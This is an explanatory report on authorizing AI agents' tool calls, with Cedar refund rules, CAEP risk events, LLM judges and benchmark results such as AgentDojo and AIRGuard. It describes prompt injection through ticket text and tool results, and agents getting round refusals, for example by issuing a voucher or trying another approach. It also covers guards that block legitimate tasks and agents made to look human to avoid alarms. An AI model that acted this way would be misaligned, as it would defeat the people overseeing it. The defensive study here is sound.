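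Pooling many runs gives a short-lived agent more history, but only if the runs are comparable. Microsoft needs 2 to 60 days to learn how a software identity normally signs in, and warns that an authorized configuration change may set off an alarm afterward. An agent given a new identity for every ticket would never complete the learning period.

The company can instead attach the baseline to the registered build and the type of task, so all ticket-answering runs share one history. When a developer registers a new prompt, part of that history becomes unreliable. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) identifies this as the main difficulty with agents, because a model of their behavior has to distinguish legitimate adaptation from compromise.

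Some signals need no baseline. *KYA* (2026), a design for rating agents' trustworthiness, adds as many as 50 points for suspicious events in the past 24 hours, such as calls to tools outside the agent's scope. Varied events add more than repeated ones, so one out-of-scope call plus one leak of personal data scores higher than ten out-of-scope calls.

### Signals designed for people

Many common signals rest on facts about human bodies and habits. A person cannot log in from Berlin and Tokyo within an hour, and usually sleeps at night. The support agent can trigger the same alarms during ordinary work:

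| Signal | What it suggests about Mia | How the agent can trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible travel | Someone else has her password | The cloud provider restarts the agent in another region |
| Work at night | Someone else is using her account | The company scheduled the run for 2 a.m. |
| Very fast actions | A program has taken over | The agent is a program |
| Unfamiliar device | A thief is logging in | Every run starts on a fresh machine |

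*Trackly* (2026), a monitoring system for web applications, treats more than 50 actions in under 60 seconds as suspicious. An agent that reviews unpaid invoices could exceed that threshold every minute. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes an agent that was active on a code platform for 56 hours without a break. Such nonstop activity helps an investigator tell whether an account belongs to a person, but the company already knows that the support agent is software.

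The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that an action is safe. A practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* expected people to instruct agents to keep business hours and simulate lunch breaks, which could make the agents' activity look human.

When an agent impersonates its user, location can be a misleading risk signal. If Mia works in Berlin and her agent runs in an Irish data center, a log that records both as Mia shows her in two countries at once. A token that identifies both lets the company compare Mia's activity with her own history and the agent's activity with the history of its build.

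For agents, Microsoft uses different signals: access to an unfamiliar resource, more sign-ins than usual, failed attempts to reach forbidden resources, and sign-ins on behalf of a user whose account is at risk. These fit software better, but Microsoft currently calculates all of them offline, after the sign-in. Microsoft says offline detections can take up to 48 hours to appear in its reports, and the agent may have finished thousands of tickets by then.

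### How changed risk reaches the policy engine

Risk can also change between one call and the next. The login service may detect the change first, and it needs a way to report it to the policy engine. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines how one system, the transmitter, sends security events to another, the receiver. The subject of an event can be a person, a device or a "robotic" principal. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the events themselves. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both as final specifications that September.

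| CAEP event | What it reports | Possible effect on ticket 812 |
|---|---|---|
| Session revoked | The login service has ended Mia's session | Stop the run |
| Credential change | Someone has added, changed or removed a password or key | Confirm the change with Mia |
| Device compliance change | Mia's laptop no longer meets the company's rules | Hold the email |
| Assurance level change | Mia has logged in by a stronger or weaker method | Lift or impose a step-up |
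| Risk level change | Mia's risk is now low, medium or high | Reconsider each further call |

If the login service finds Mia's password in a data breach, the main contents of the event could look like this. (The event's type is a web address in the standard, shortened here to its last part.)

```json
{
  "sub_id": { "format": "email", "email": "mia@company.example" },
  "events": {
    "risk-level-change": {
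      "principal": "USER",
      "previous_level": "LOW",
      "current_level": "HIGH",
      "risk_reason": "PASSWORD_FOUND_IN_DATA_BREACH"
    }
  }
}
```

The event would change the decision on call B as follows:

1. At 10:02, the policy engine permits call A. Mia's risk level is low.
2. At 10:03, the login service finds the password and sends a signed event.
3. The receiver checks the signature and the issuer, then stores the new level where the policy engine can look it up.
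4. At 10:04, the agent requests call B. The agent, Mia, the address and the message are all in order, but the company's rule requires low risk, so the engine no longer permits the email.

This assumes that the login service pushes the event to the receiver. The framework also lets the receiver poll for events, and if it polled every five minutes, call B could go through before the event arrived.

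The company could let the email proceed after step-up authentication. Microsoft notes that software identities cannot perform multifactor authentication, so the request for a second factor has to go to Mia, not the agent. A thief who had logged in as Mia would also see a confirmation button in the support software, so she should confirm with something the thief lacks, such as a hardware key, or a colleague should decide instead.

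The standards leave several choices to the company, which decides for each deployment whether an event is only information or requires a particular response. CAEP does not attach probabilities to its three levels, so one supplier's "high" may correspond to another's "medium". It lists users, devices and sessions among the possible affected parties but has no separate category for agents, so the sender and receiver have to agree on how to describe an agent.

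Event tokens also must not contain the usual expiry entry, so if the event that lowers Mia's level is lost, she could stay at "high" until someone notices. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes use cases for the first three events in the table, so a company should check whether its supplier also sends risk levels.

### A language model as the judge of risk

Fixed rules are hard to write for tasks that nobody anticipated. Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model*, propose that a second language model judge such tasks. (TBAC is task-based access control, which grants permissions for one task and only for its duration.) The three work at Cisco, and their design has four steps:

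1. The agent submits its goal.
2. The judge receives the goal, some security principles, and a list of tools with a risk score for each, based on how critical the tool is to the business.
3. The judge drafts the permissions for the task, combines the tools' scores into one score *R*, and estimates its own uncertainty *v* from 0 to 1.
4. If *R* or *v* exceeds its threshold, a security officer decides. Otherwise, the system issues a token without asking anyone.

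Fleming and colleagues suggest setting *R* to the highest score of any tool in the plan. They list several ways to estimate *v*, such as asking several models, or the same model several times, and measuring how much the answers differ. Measuring disagreement is more informative than using the judge's stated confidence, but models that share a mistake would still agree.

They illustrate the design with two scenarios, using thresholds of 8.0 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty:

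| Task | Tool scores | *R* | *v* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a compromised database and restore a backup | 9.5 and 7.0 | 9.5 | 0.75 | Security officer decides |
| Count new sales leads and post the number in Slack | 3.0 and 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.10 | Automatic approval |

These scenarios are the only results. Fleming and colleagues chose the numbers instead of running an experiment, so the scenarios explain the rule but are not evidence that a model can produce reliable values for *R* and *v*. They leave open how to calibrate the uncertainty, so that estimates with a stated uncertainty of 10% are wrong about 10% of the time, and how to stop prompt injection from lowering *R* or *v*.

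The design has other weaknesses for the support agent. The judge starts from the agent's account of its goal, which may already reflect a hidden instruction. Because the design scores each tool, reading one invoice through `query_billing` gets the same score as reading 40,000. Fleming and colleagues suggest saving time by storing approved decisions and reusing them for identical requests. But a stored approval would still apply after Mia's risk level changed, unless the company canceled it when the event arrived.

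### When a review is worth its cost

A company can combine likelihood and size by comparing the expected loss with the cost of a review. Let *p* be the probability that a call is improper, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of asking a person. The policy engine asks if

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a review costs 5 euros, including the delay, and one call in 1,000 is improper. The company's other rules already permit three calls: call A, a refund by an employee with a high limit, and an export by a reporting agent. With invented losses, the rule gives:

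| Call | Possible loss | Expected loss at 0.1% | Expected loss at 1% | Ask above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one invoice | 200 euros | 0.20 euros: permit | 2 euros: permit | 2.5% |
| Refund | 1,000 euros | 1 euro: permit | 10 euros: ask | 0.5% |
| Export all invoices | 500,000 euros | 500 euros: ask | 5,000 euros: ask | 0.001% |

A tenfold rise in probability changes only the decision on the refund. An improper read would do too little harm to justify a review even after the rise, and the export needs a review either way. The last column, *c* / *L*, is the probability above which a review is worthwhile. If the reviewer caught only half of the improper calls, these thresholds would double.

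Reversibility lowers *L*. If the company could recover the money in 90% of cases, a wrong refund would cost an average of 100 euros, and even with a 1% chance of error the expected loss would be 1 euro.

An anomaly score cannot be used directly as *p*. The score of 0.1 in the request for call A means that the call is not very unusual, not that it has a 10% chance of being improper. The company has to work out how much an alarm should raise *p*. In Shavit's test, the baseline from earlier sessions flagged 7.2% of hijacked calls and 5% of normal ones. By Bayes' rule, an alarm from that baseline raises a starting probability of 0.1% to only about 0.14%, so the refund still passes. An alarm from the plan check raises the same 0.1% to about 1.5%, so the refund goes to a person.

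### What happens if the probability is wrong

Suppose the company assumes that 0.1% of calls are improper, but the true figure is 0.6%. The expected losses are then 1.20 euros for the read, 6 euros for the refund and 3,000 euros for the export. The company makes the wrong decision only on the refund, where it loses an average of 6 euros, only 1 euro more than a review costs. If the true figure were 3%, it would lose 30 euros per refund, 25 more than the review costs. Overestimates also cost money. If the company assumed 1% and the true figure were 0.1%, it would spend 5 euros reviewing each refund to prevent an average loss of 1 euro.

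Such errors are likely because improper calls are rare. If reviewers check 500 randomly chosen refunds and find none improper, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which is above the refund's threshold. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviews with no improper refunds and cost 15,000 euros, and an attacker could still change the rate overnight afterwards.

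The company doesn't need a precise estimate for the export. Its assumed 0.1% would have to be 100 times too high before a review stopped being worthwhile, so always requiring a review gives the same result with less work. The estimate for the read would have to be 25 times too low to change the decision. But the calculation treats each call separately, so the company still needs running totals to catch small losses that add up.

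## How are the inputs combined into one decision?

Comparing the expected loss with the cost of a review makes sense only for calls that the company's other rules already permit. Ben may not see account 456, and a low anomaly score should not get him the invoice. The policy engine therefore needs an order in which to use the seven inputs. One workable order is:

1. **Establish the facts.** The enforcement point verifies the agent and the user, looks up the resource and its owner, works out what the call would do, and loads the intent certificate, the session record and the risk signals. It marks any fact that is missing or too old.
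2. **Apply absolute prohibitions.** The engine refuses some calls whatever the other inputs are, such as deleting the billing database.
3. **Compute the permitted set.** The call must be within the authority that the user, the agent and the token share, and within what the user asked for. Otherwise the engine refuses it.
4. **Choose an outcome.** For a call in the permitted set, session state and risk determine whether the engine permits it, narrows it, defers it, asks for approval or refuses it.

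Errico also checks absolute prohibitions first and ignores context when doing so, so an invented emergency cannot get a production database deleted. His third step is more flexible. If an action is denied by default, a clear match with the user's request can change the denial to an approval request or even a permit. For example, an agent could be allowed to delete records because the user asked it to clean up test data. Under the order above, someone would have to write a rule permitting such deletions on request. Writing these rules takes more work, but it keeps the engine from misreading a request and permitting an action that no rule allows.

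### Why a weighted score is a poor substitute

The inputs differ in how well a company can verify them and in how far the model can influence them:

| Input | Who asserts it | How the company verifies it | Can the model influence it? | If missing or too old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Identity service | Certificate and hash of the build | Only if it can change its own prompts or tools | Deny |
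| Delegated user | Login service | Signed token or message | No | Deny |
| Resource | Model gives the number, billing system gives the owner | Lookup at the time of the call | It can pick another invoice but not change the owner | Deny |
| Action | Model picks the tool, the tool's author describes the effect | Tests of the tool, checks on arguments | It can pick another tool but not change what the tool does | Deny |
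| Intent | Mia, through a message or form | Signed message, tested form or classifier | Not if the certificate ignores its output | Ask Mia |
| Session state | Enforcement point | Hash-chained log | Only through the calls it makes | Assume sensitive data and untrusted text |
| Risk signals | Login service, monitoring software | Signed events, tests of the alarms | Yes, by making calls that look normal | Fetch again, then deny |

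Suppose the engine instead scored each input from 0 to 1 and permitted any call with an average of at least 0.85. When Ben requests invoice 3107, the delegated user scores 0 and the other six inputs score 1. The average is 6/7, or about 0.857, so Ben gets the invoice.

Suppose Mia makes the same request, but it is a little vague and the agent's behavior is slightly unusual, so intent and risk each score 0.5. The average is again 6/7, so an engine that compares the average to a threshold cannot permit Mia's call and refuse Ben's.

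The company could give the user's identity so much weight that a score of zero always blocks the call. That weight would act as a veto, but it could stop working when someone adjusted the weights. Adding scores together also helps attackers, who cannot forge Mia's token but may be able to make the agent's calls look ordinary. A good risk score would then make up for a failed identity check. As with the model's reasoning, a weak input should only be able to make the decision stricter.

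### The five outcomes in AARM

A yes or no is not enough for the last step. AARM, Errico's specification, requires five outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens to the call | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ALLOW | It runs unchanged | Call A |
| MODIFY | It runs with changed arguments | The engine removes a second email recipient that the model took from the ticket |
| DEFER | It waits for information | Mia's risk level is out of date |
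| STEP_UP | It waits for a person's approval | The model chose the amount of a refund after reading the ticket |
| DENY | It does not run | Mia asked only for an answer, and the agent requests a refund |

A deferral gives the system time to find a missing fact, whereas an approval request needs a person to accept the action. Errico requires a deferral when a rule refers to a fact that is not yet in the session record, when two rules of equal priority conflict, or when the engine calculates a confidence score and it is below a set threshold.

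A deferred call must not run just because time has run out, so the default after a timeout is DENY. Calls that depend on a deferred call must also wait. If the engine defers a refund, the email announcing the refund waits, but the agent can still read another invoice. Errico also limits how many calls a session can have on hold, and the engine denies further calls once the session reaches that limit.

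The standard request format allows only true or false, so the engine has to return "false" for a deferral or an approval request and use the details of the reply to distinguish it from a denial.

Narrowing a call is riskier. If the engine returned "true" with a note to remove an email's second recipient, an enforcement point that ignored the note would send the email to both recipients. Gazitt and colleagues let an enforcement point reject a reply it cannot fully interpret, but do not require it to. The engine can instead return "false" with a suggested narrower call, which the enforcement point then submits as a new request.

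### A refund rule in Cedar

Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, has two kinds of rule, `permit` and `forbid`. Cedar's documentation explains how they combine:

- If any `forbid` rule applies, the result is Deny.
- Otherwise, if any `permit` rule applies, the result is Allow.
- If no rule applies, the result is Deny.

XACML calls this approach deny-overrides. Its main advantage is that a prohibition stays in force whatever permissions someone adds later. AARM instead gives each rule a numerical priority. If the rule with the higher number takes precedence, a new permission with priority 200 could override a prohibition with priority 100.

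For the support agent that can issue refunds, the company could write these rules, with amounts in cents:

```cedar
// R1: which refunds the agent may issue
permit (
  principal is User,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Account
)
when {
  context.agent == "support-agent" &&
  context.ticket.status == "open" &&
  context.ticket.assignee == principal &&
  context.ticket.account == resource &&
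  context.certificate.actions.contains("refund") &&
  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.amount <= principal.refund_limit &&
  context.amount <= context.certificate.max_amount
};

// R2: untrusted text must not determine the amount
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.read_untrusted &&
  !context.certificate.amount_from_user
}
unless {
  context has approved_call &&
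  context.approved_call == context.call_hash
};

// R3: no refunds if the user's account may be compromised
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.user_risk != "low" };
```

Suppose Mia opens a refund form for ticket 812 and enters 40 euros. The agent reads the ticket, which is untrusted text, and requests the refund. Cedar evaluates the rules as follows:

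- **R1 applies.** The ticket is open, assigned to Mia and from account 456. The certificate includes refunds, and 4,000 cents is within both Mia's limit of 5,000 and the certificate's limit of 4,000.
- **R2 does not apply.** The agent has read untrusted text, but the amount came from Mia.
- **R3 does not apply.** Mia's risk level is low.

The result is Allow. The table changes one thing at a time, except that the third row builds on the second. If Mia names no amount, the certificate's limit is her own limit of 50 euros.

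| Change | R1 | R2 | R3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Applies | – | – | Allow |
| Mia asks for a refund but names no amount | Applies | Applies | – | Deny |
| Mia then approves this exact call | Applies | – | – | Allow |
| Mia asks only for an answer | – | Applies | – | Deny |
| Mia's risk level is high | Applies | – | Applies | Deny |

The enforcement point should ask Mia for approval when she names no amount, but it should refuse when she asked only for an answer, because her approval would not make R1 apply. Cedar returns Deny with R2 as the reason in both cases, so the company can run it twice to tell them apart. The first run uses only R1 and R3, and a Deny is final. If the first run returns Allow, the second run uses all three rules. A Deny from the second run can come only from R2, so the enforcement point then asks Mia for approval.

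Small details can change what a rule does. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a refund rule for agents on its AgentCore service. The stated limit is "$500 or less", but the rule checks that the amount is less than 500, so it doesn't permit a refund of exactly $500.

On AgentCore, the context of an ordinary rule contains only the tool's arguments, so the company could not use `read_untrusted` there. AWS also offers temporal rules, which can test earlier calls. AWS's example permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent looked up within the past hour. That would stop a transfer to a mistyped account number, but if the balance tool accepts the attacker's account, a hidden instruction could tell the model to look it up first.

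### When an input is missing or out of date

R3 contains a dangerous mistake. If the login service is down and the request has no `user_risk`, evaluating R3 causes an error. Cedar skips rules that cause errors, so only R1 applies and the refund goes through.

One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) describes the same problem with a rule meant to block connections to an administrator's endpoint unless they came from the administrators' network. For connections from elsewhere, the software left out the network entry instead of setting it to false, so Cedar skipped the rule and allowed the connections.

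Skipping is safe for a permission. If the ticket were missing, Cedar would skip R1, and without a permission the result would be Deny. The company can therefore move the risk test into R1, or change the last line of R3 so that a missing value counts as a risk:

```cedar
unless { context has user_risk && context.user_risk == "low" };
```

One Cloud Please also recommends a schema, which lists the fields and their types, so that Cedar can warn about such mistakes before anyone uses the rule. The enforcement point can also refuse a call whenever Cedar reports an error alongside Allow.

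Cedar's designers considered denying every request that caused an error, but decided against it because adding one faulty rule to an application with 100 working ones could make it refuse everything. That is a good reason for a photo-sharing site, but a company that issues refunds would probably prefer a brief halt to issuing them without a risk check. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) likewise lists fail-closed execution, in which a call does not run if a check fails, among the safeguards against irreversible effects.

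The company can set a maximum age for each fact and treat anything older as missing. Mia's risk level might be valid for five minutes and an invoice's owner for a day. If the risk level is too old, the engine defers the refund while the enforcement point fetches a new level, and denies the refund if none arrives in time. Errico requires data without a label to be treated as having the company's highest sensitivity level.

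### Two conflicts between inputs

When Mia enters 40 euros in the refund form and the agent then reads ticket 812, her intent supports the refund, but the session state counts against it because the agent has read untrusted text. The engine has to check what that text could have changed, rather than compare the strength of the two inputs. Because Mia chose the account and the amount herself, a hidden instruction could at most trigger the refund she wanted or a smaller one, so the engine can permit the refund.

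If she didn't enter the amount, the customer's text might have raised it from 40 euros to 50, so R2 requires her approval. Even when she enters the amount, a running total is needed to stop the agent from issuing the same refund twice.

In the opposite case, the request is unclear but the action is harmless. Mia types "please sort out 812", and the agent requests call A. She may want a reply, a refund or both, so the classifier's confidence is low. Under AARM, low confidence would lead to a deferral. But every plausible interpretation of her request requires the agent to read the invoice, so asking Mia at this point would take up her time without changing the decision. The engine can permit call A and ask her when the agent requests a refund, because only some interpretations include one. None of them requires reading account 789's invoices, so the engine should not permit that on the same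 grounds.

### Binding a decision to the exact arguments

A decision about a 40-euro refund must not apply to a 45-euro one. The arguments could change if the model revised the call while Mia was reading the approval request, or if faulty software built the call again after she approved it. As with the approved email, the enforcement point can use a hash to prevent this:

1. It stores the complete call and writes it in a fixed form, for example with the arguments in alphabetical order, so that the same call always has the same hash.
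2. It shows Mia the stored arguments, not the model's description of them.
3. When she approves, it saves the hash with her approval. R2 compares this value with the hash of the call that is about to run.
4. It evaluates the rules again, because the ticket may have closed or Mia's risk level may have changed while the call waited.
5. It runs the stored copy and marks the approval as used.

The second step matters because, as Errico notes, researchers have shown that attackers can forge approval dialogs so that a person approves a different action from the one shown. Only the enforcement point can stop the altered call, but AARM also requires a signed receipt with the arguments, the decision and the result, which can reveal the mismatch afterward.

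A hash protects only the text of the arguments, which may refer to something that can change. If Mia approves an email to "the address on file" and someone then edits that address, the hash stays the same but the message goes to the new address. The enforcement point should look up the address before computing the hash and include it. If a command runs a script, the hash should also cover the script and any files it loads.

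### Fixed rules or a model as judge?

Fixed rules return the same result for the same inputs. A company can test them in advance and explain a refusal later, and text in a ticket cannot create an exception to them. However, they cover only what the people who wrote them anticipated. For example, R1 to R3 would not stop the agent from telling the customer that late fees never apply, but a language model that reads the email might detect the mistake.

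Hyrax reports that Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) and let 116 through, in an experiment where human testers stopped 13.6% of the same commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authorization when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous. A judge is therefore least reliable in some of the cases where a company most wants its help.

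A policy engine can combine fixed rules with a classifier. In Claude Code, Anthropic applies fixed permission rules before the classifier, except those that allow almost anything. For example, a rule allowing every command that begins with `python` would let dangerous commands skip the classifier.

For the support agent, fixed rules can decide which actions are prohibited and which are permitted, and a judge can then require approval for a permitted action. Letting the judge replace Mia's approval, as Anthropic's classifier does for its users, is a bigger step. It may be worthwhile if Mia misses more improper refunds than the judge does, but the company would have to measure both miss rates on its own refunds.

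A language model can also help earlier, by writing the rules. AWS converts a sentence such as "allow refunds of less than $500" into a Cedar rule. A person can review the rule once, and the engine then applies it the same way to every later request. The reviewer has to check details such as whether a refund of exactly $500 is allowed.

### Approval fatigue

Each request for approval also makes later ones less effective. According to Hyrax, Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is hard to explain without fatigue or habit. Anthropic's users also approve 97% of permission requests, but that figure alone is weak evidence because most requests may be harmless.

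*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear. The two groups overlap. The reports do not show how often approval prevented harm, because people rarely report incidents that were avoided.

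Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people may keep approving an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with their work. A company should therefore be careful with software that learns from past approvals. If Mia has approved 200 refunds without reading them, the software could count those approvals as evidence that she trusts the agent with refunds.

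*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that "Always allow" buttons reduce the number of approval requests but quietly widen what the agent can do. It also finds that most approval requests in real products show only a raw command on a single line. Mia would make a better decision if the screen showed "Refund 40 euros to account 456. Amount chosen by the agent after reading the customer's ticket." With R2, she sees this request only when she has not set the amount herself.

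### When a refusal goes back to the agent

An agent can continue its task after an action is refused. *A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw* (2026) demonstrates this with OpenClaw, an existing agent framework. An enforcement point checks every tool call with Cedar directly before the tool runs. If Cedar denies a call, the tool does not run, and the agent receives the reason and, where appropriate, a hint about what might be allowed. The model can then choose a safer action, ask for clarification or approval, or give up. The rules are deliberately simple, and the demonstration does not measure how often replanning succeeds.

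For the refund without an amount from Mia, the reply could be:

```json
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "reason_user": "Mia has not set the amount.",
    "reason_admin": "R2",
    "next_step": "request_approval"
  }
}
```

The agent can now request approval instead of repeating the call, but it may also use the refusal to look for a way around the rule. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent continued with another approach. The practitioner could not tell whether the agent still respected the limit.

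If the support agent responded to the refusal by issuing a 40-euro voucher, the customer would get the same benefit without Mia's approval. The company should therefore base its rules on an action's effects, such as giving a customer money or credit. It should also count refusals in the session record. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Hints should name an acceptable next step without revealing thresholds that a misled agent could stay just below.

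A follow-up, *Beyond Denial* (2026), lets the agent find out what the rules allow before it plans. The support agent could learn that it may refund account 456 but needs an amount from Mia, and ask her at the start. Cedar still checks every call when the agent makes it, because the ticket, the session record or Mia's risk level may have changed since the agent planned.

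## How well do these checks work, and what do they cost?

A policy engine that refused every call would stop every attack, but Mia would have to answer all her tickets herself. A useful test therefore reports four results together:

- how many harmful calls the checks stop
- how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes
- how much delay the checks add
- how many approvals they demand from people

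Improving one of these often makes another worse. If a company requires approval for every email, fewer wrong emails may go out, but customers wait longer and Mia has more requests to read. Agents fail at some tasks even without checks, so the number of completed tasks also needs to be compared with the number the same agent completes without them.

### What an AgentDojo score means

Researchers have tested FIDES, CaMeL and aiAuthZ on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four settings: office work, Slack, travel booking and banking. Each setting has invented data, tools, ordinary tasks and attacker goals. In the banking setting, for example, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while an attacker uses hidden text to tell it to send money elsewhere. There are 97 tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing each task with every goal in its setting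 gives 629 security cases.

After each run, ordinary program code inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see what the agent did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the hidden text might mislead it too. They report three scores:

| Score | Measured on | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | 97 tasks without an attack | The agent completes the user's task |
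| Utility under attack | 629 security cases | The agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects |
| Targeted attack success | 629 security cases | The agent achieves the attacker's goal |

A defense that shuts the agent down whenever it sees suspicious text stops both the attack and the task. An attack success rate of 1% therefore does not mean that the agent did its job in the other 99% of cases.

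A weak model can also score well on security. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions. A defense's score therefore means little unless it is compared with the same model's score without the defense.

The benchmark doesn't cover all seven inputs. Its attacks are placed in text the agent reads while working for its rightful user, so they don't test whether a policy engine can tell Mia from Ben or detect an unregistered build. None of the three scores includes delay or approvals.

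AgentDojo remains in use. *StepGuard* (2026) tests its guard on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks and helpful instructions from third parties. Those instructions make the test more realistic for a support agent, which has to act on customers' messages without obeying every instruction in them.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system for controlling tool calls, in which a language model writes rules from the user's request. The rules list the tools the agent may call and the arguments it may use. After each tool result, the model can propose new rules, and a logic solver checks whether they would permit anything the old ones did not. The system applies stricter rules automatically but needs approval for looser ones.

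The inputs are thus the user's request, the action with its arguments, and what the agent has learned during the session. Using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules, Shi and colleagues measured these attack success rates:

| Benchmark | No defense | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB, with ten agent scenarios | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Progent also did better than the existing defenses in the comparison. One of these removed whole tools that the task did not seem to need. It stopped fewer attacks and let the agent complete fewer tasks than Progent did, because it ignored the arguments passed to each tool.

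The tests simulated a careless user by automatically approving every looser rule. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hidden instructions in a tool result could loosen the rules during an update. The solver would detect the change, but automatic approval would let it through. The rules also cover only tool calls, so they would not stop a false statement in the agent's answer to Mia.

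*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer system that uses more of the seven inputs. Before a call runs, the system identifies the type of action, the target, the expected effect and the text that prompted the call. It compares these with what the user's task and the company's policy authorize. It also considers the estimated risk, the earlier steps and how trusted the source and target are. A low risk estimate cannot authorize a call that the task does not cover.

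Qin and colleagues compared AIRGuard with two other defenses. ARGUS checks whether trustworthy evidence supports the agent's decisions, and MELON runs the agent again with the user's task masked and compares the tool calls. One benchmark, DTAP-150, has 50 legitimate and 100 malicious tasks in areas such as finance, law and telecoms. Each cell shows the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of legitimate tasks completed:

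| Defense | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.3-codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% / 94% | 7% / 90% | 22% / 86% | 27% / 90% |
| ARGUS | 4% / 52% | 1% / 56% | 7% / 60% | 4% / 60% |
| MELON | 5% / 42% | 7% / 42% | 5% / 52% | 6% / 50% |
| AIRGuard | 6% / 76% | 1% / 72% | 4% / 75% | 3% / 78% |

AIRGuard let the agents complete far more tasks than the other two defenses did, but it still lowered their completion rate by 11 to 18 percentage points. Whether that reduction is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are.

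If one task in 1,000 involves an attack and the benchmark's rates hold, then over 100,000 tasks with Sonnet 4.6, AIRGuard would prevent 6 successful attacks and lose about 18,000 legitimate tasks, or 3,000 for each attack prevented. With GPT-5.3-codex, which is less resistant to attacks on its own, it would lose about 500 legitimate tasks for each attack prevented.

If each lost task costs Mia five euros of her time, preventing one attack costs about 15,000 euros with Sonnet 4.6. That would be reasonable for an export of all invoices but far too much for a 40-euro refund. A company's routine tickets may trigger fewer refusals than the benchmark's tasks do, so the company should measure its own refusal rate before deciding.

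The other benchmark, AgentTrap, hides attacks in add-on instructions and helper scripts. With GPT-5.3-codex, AIRGuard reduced attack success from 63.7% to 9.9% without lowering task completion. With the other three models, it lowered task completion by four percentage points.

The ranking of the defenses on AgentTrap is less certain. With GPT-5.4-mini, more attacks succeeded under ARGUS (20 of 91, or 22.0%) and MELON (17, or 18.7%) than with no defense (12, or 13.2%). Chance could explain part of the difference, and so could the way Qin and colleagues set up the other defenses.

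One AgentTrap case also shows how a guard can stop an attack by blocking useful work. The agent had procurement documents, some of them misleading, and the attack was meant to make it produce a false ranking of vendors. AIRGuard refused the first call, which would have read the vendor list, and the agent produced no ranking. The refusal did not depend on recognizing the misleading text.

### What does a single input contribute?

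To measure how much one input contributes, researchers would have to remove it, leave everything else unchanged and repeat the test. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) comes closest to doing this. Its system examines tools before a company admits them, then checks each call against the task's permissions and the earlier steps.

They wrote 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with a sequence of calls. In one sequence, an agent reads database records and then updates a project on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. Each call is acceptable alone, but together they could send the records outside the company.

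Ravindran and Deochake implemented the policy as logic rules, as ordinary program code, and as instructions to the language model GPT-OSS-120B. All three versions judged every scenario correctly. They then weakened the program code:

| Version of the code | Single calls correct | Sequences correct | Wrongly permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Without rules on combinations | 12 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 4 |
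| Simplified further | 10 of 12 | 2 of 8 | 6 |

The second row shows much of what session state contributes. Without rules that connect the calls, the code permits four harmful sequences but makes no new mistakes on single calls. However, Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, and they say the perfect scores show that the rules match the scenarios, not how well the system would work in a company.

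They also added evidence about the tools one layer at a time. The 16 tools included eight malicious versions whose descriptions matched the originals. With the logic rules, the results were:

| Evidence about the tool | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Description | 50% |
| Plus its requests to the operating system | 81% |
| Plus its effects in a simulated run | 88% |
| Plus analysis of its source code | 81% |

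Decisions based on the descriptions alone were no better than chance. Adding the last layer exposed one more malicious tool, but it also caused the rules to reject two legitimate tools because their code contained powerful functions. An additional input can therefore make decisions worse if the rules don't distinguish a dangerous ability from a harmful use of it.

The aiAuthZ comparison isolated the effect of the signed user identity. Shi and colleagues turned off Progent's rule updates, which left only the rules written from the original request. More attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks, so information from the session helped block attacks and complete tasks.

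Qin and colleagues put AIRGuard's policy in the model's prompt but did not enforce it. With this setup, 17% of attacks on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded, compared with 22% without a defense and 4% with enforcement. This is good evidence for checking calls outside the model, but it does not show which of AIRGuard's inputs matter, because the test did not remove any of them.

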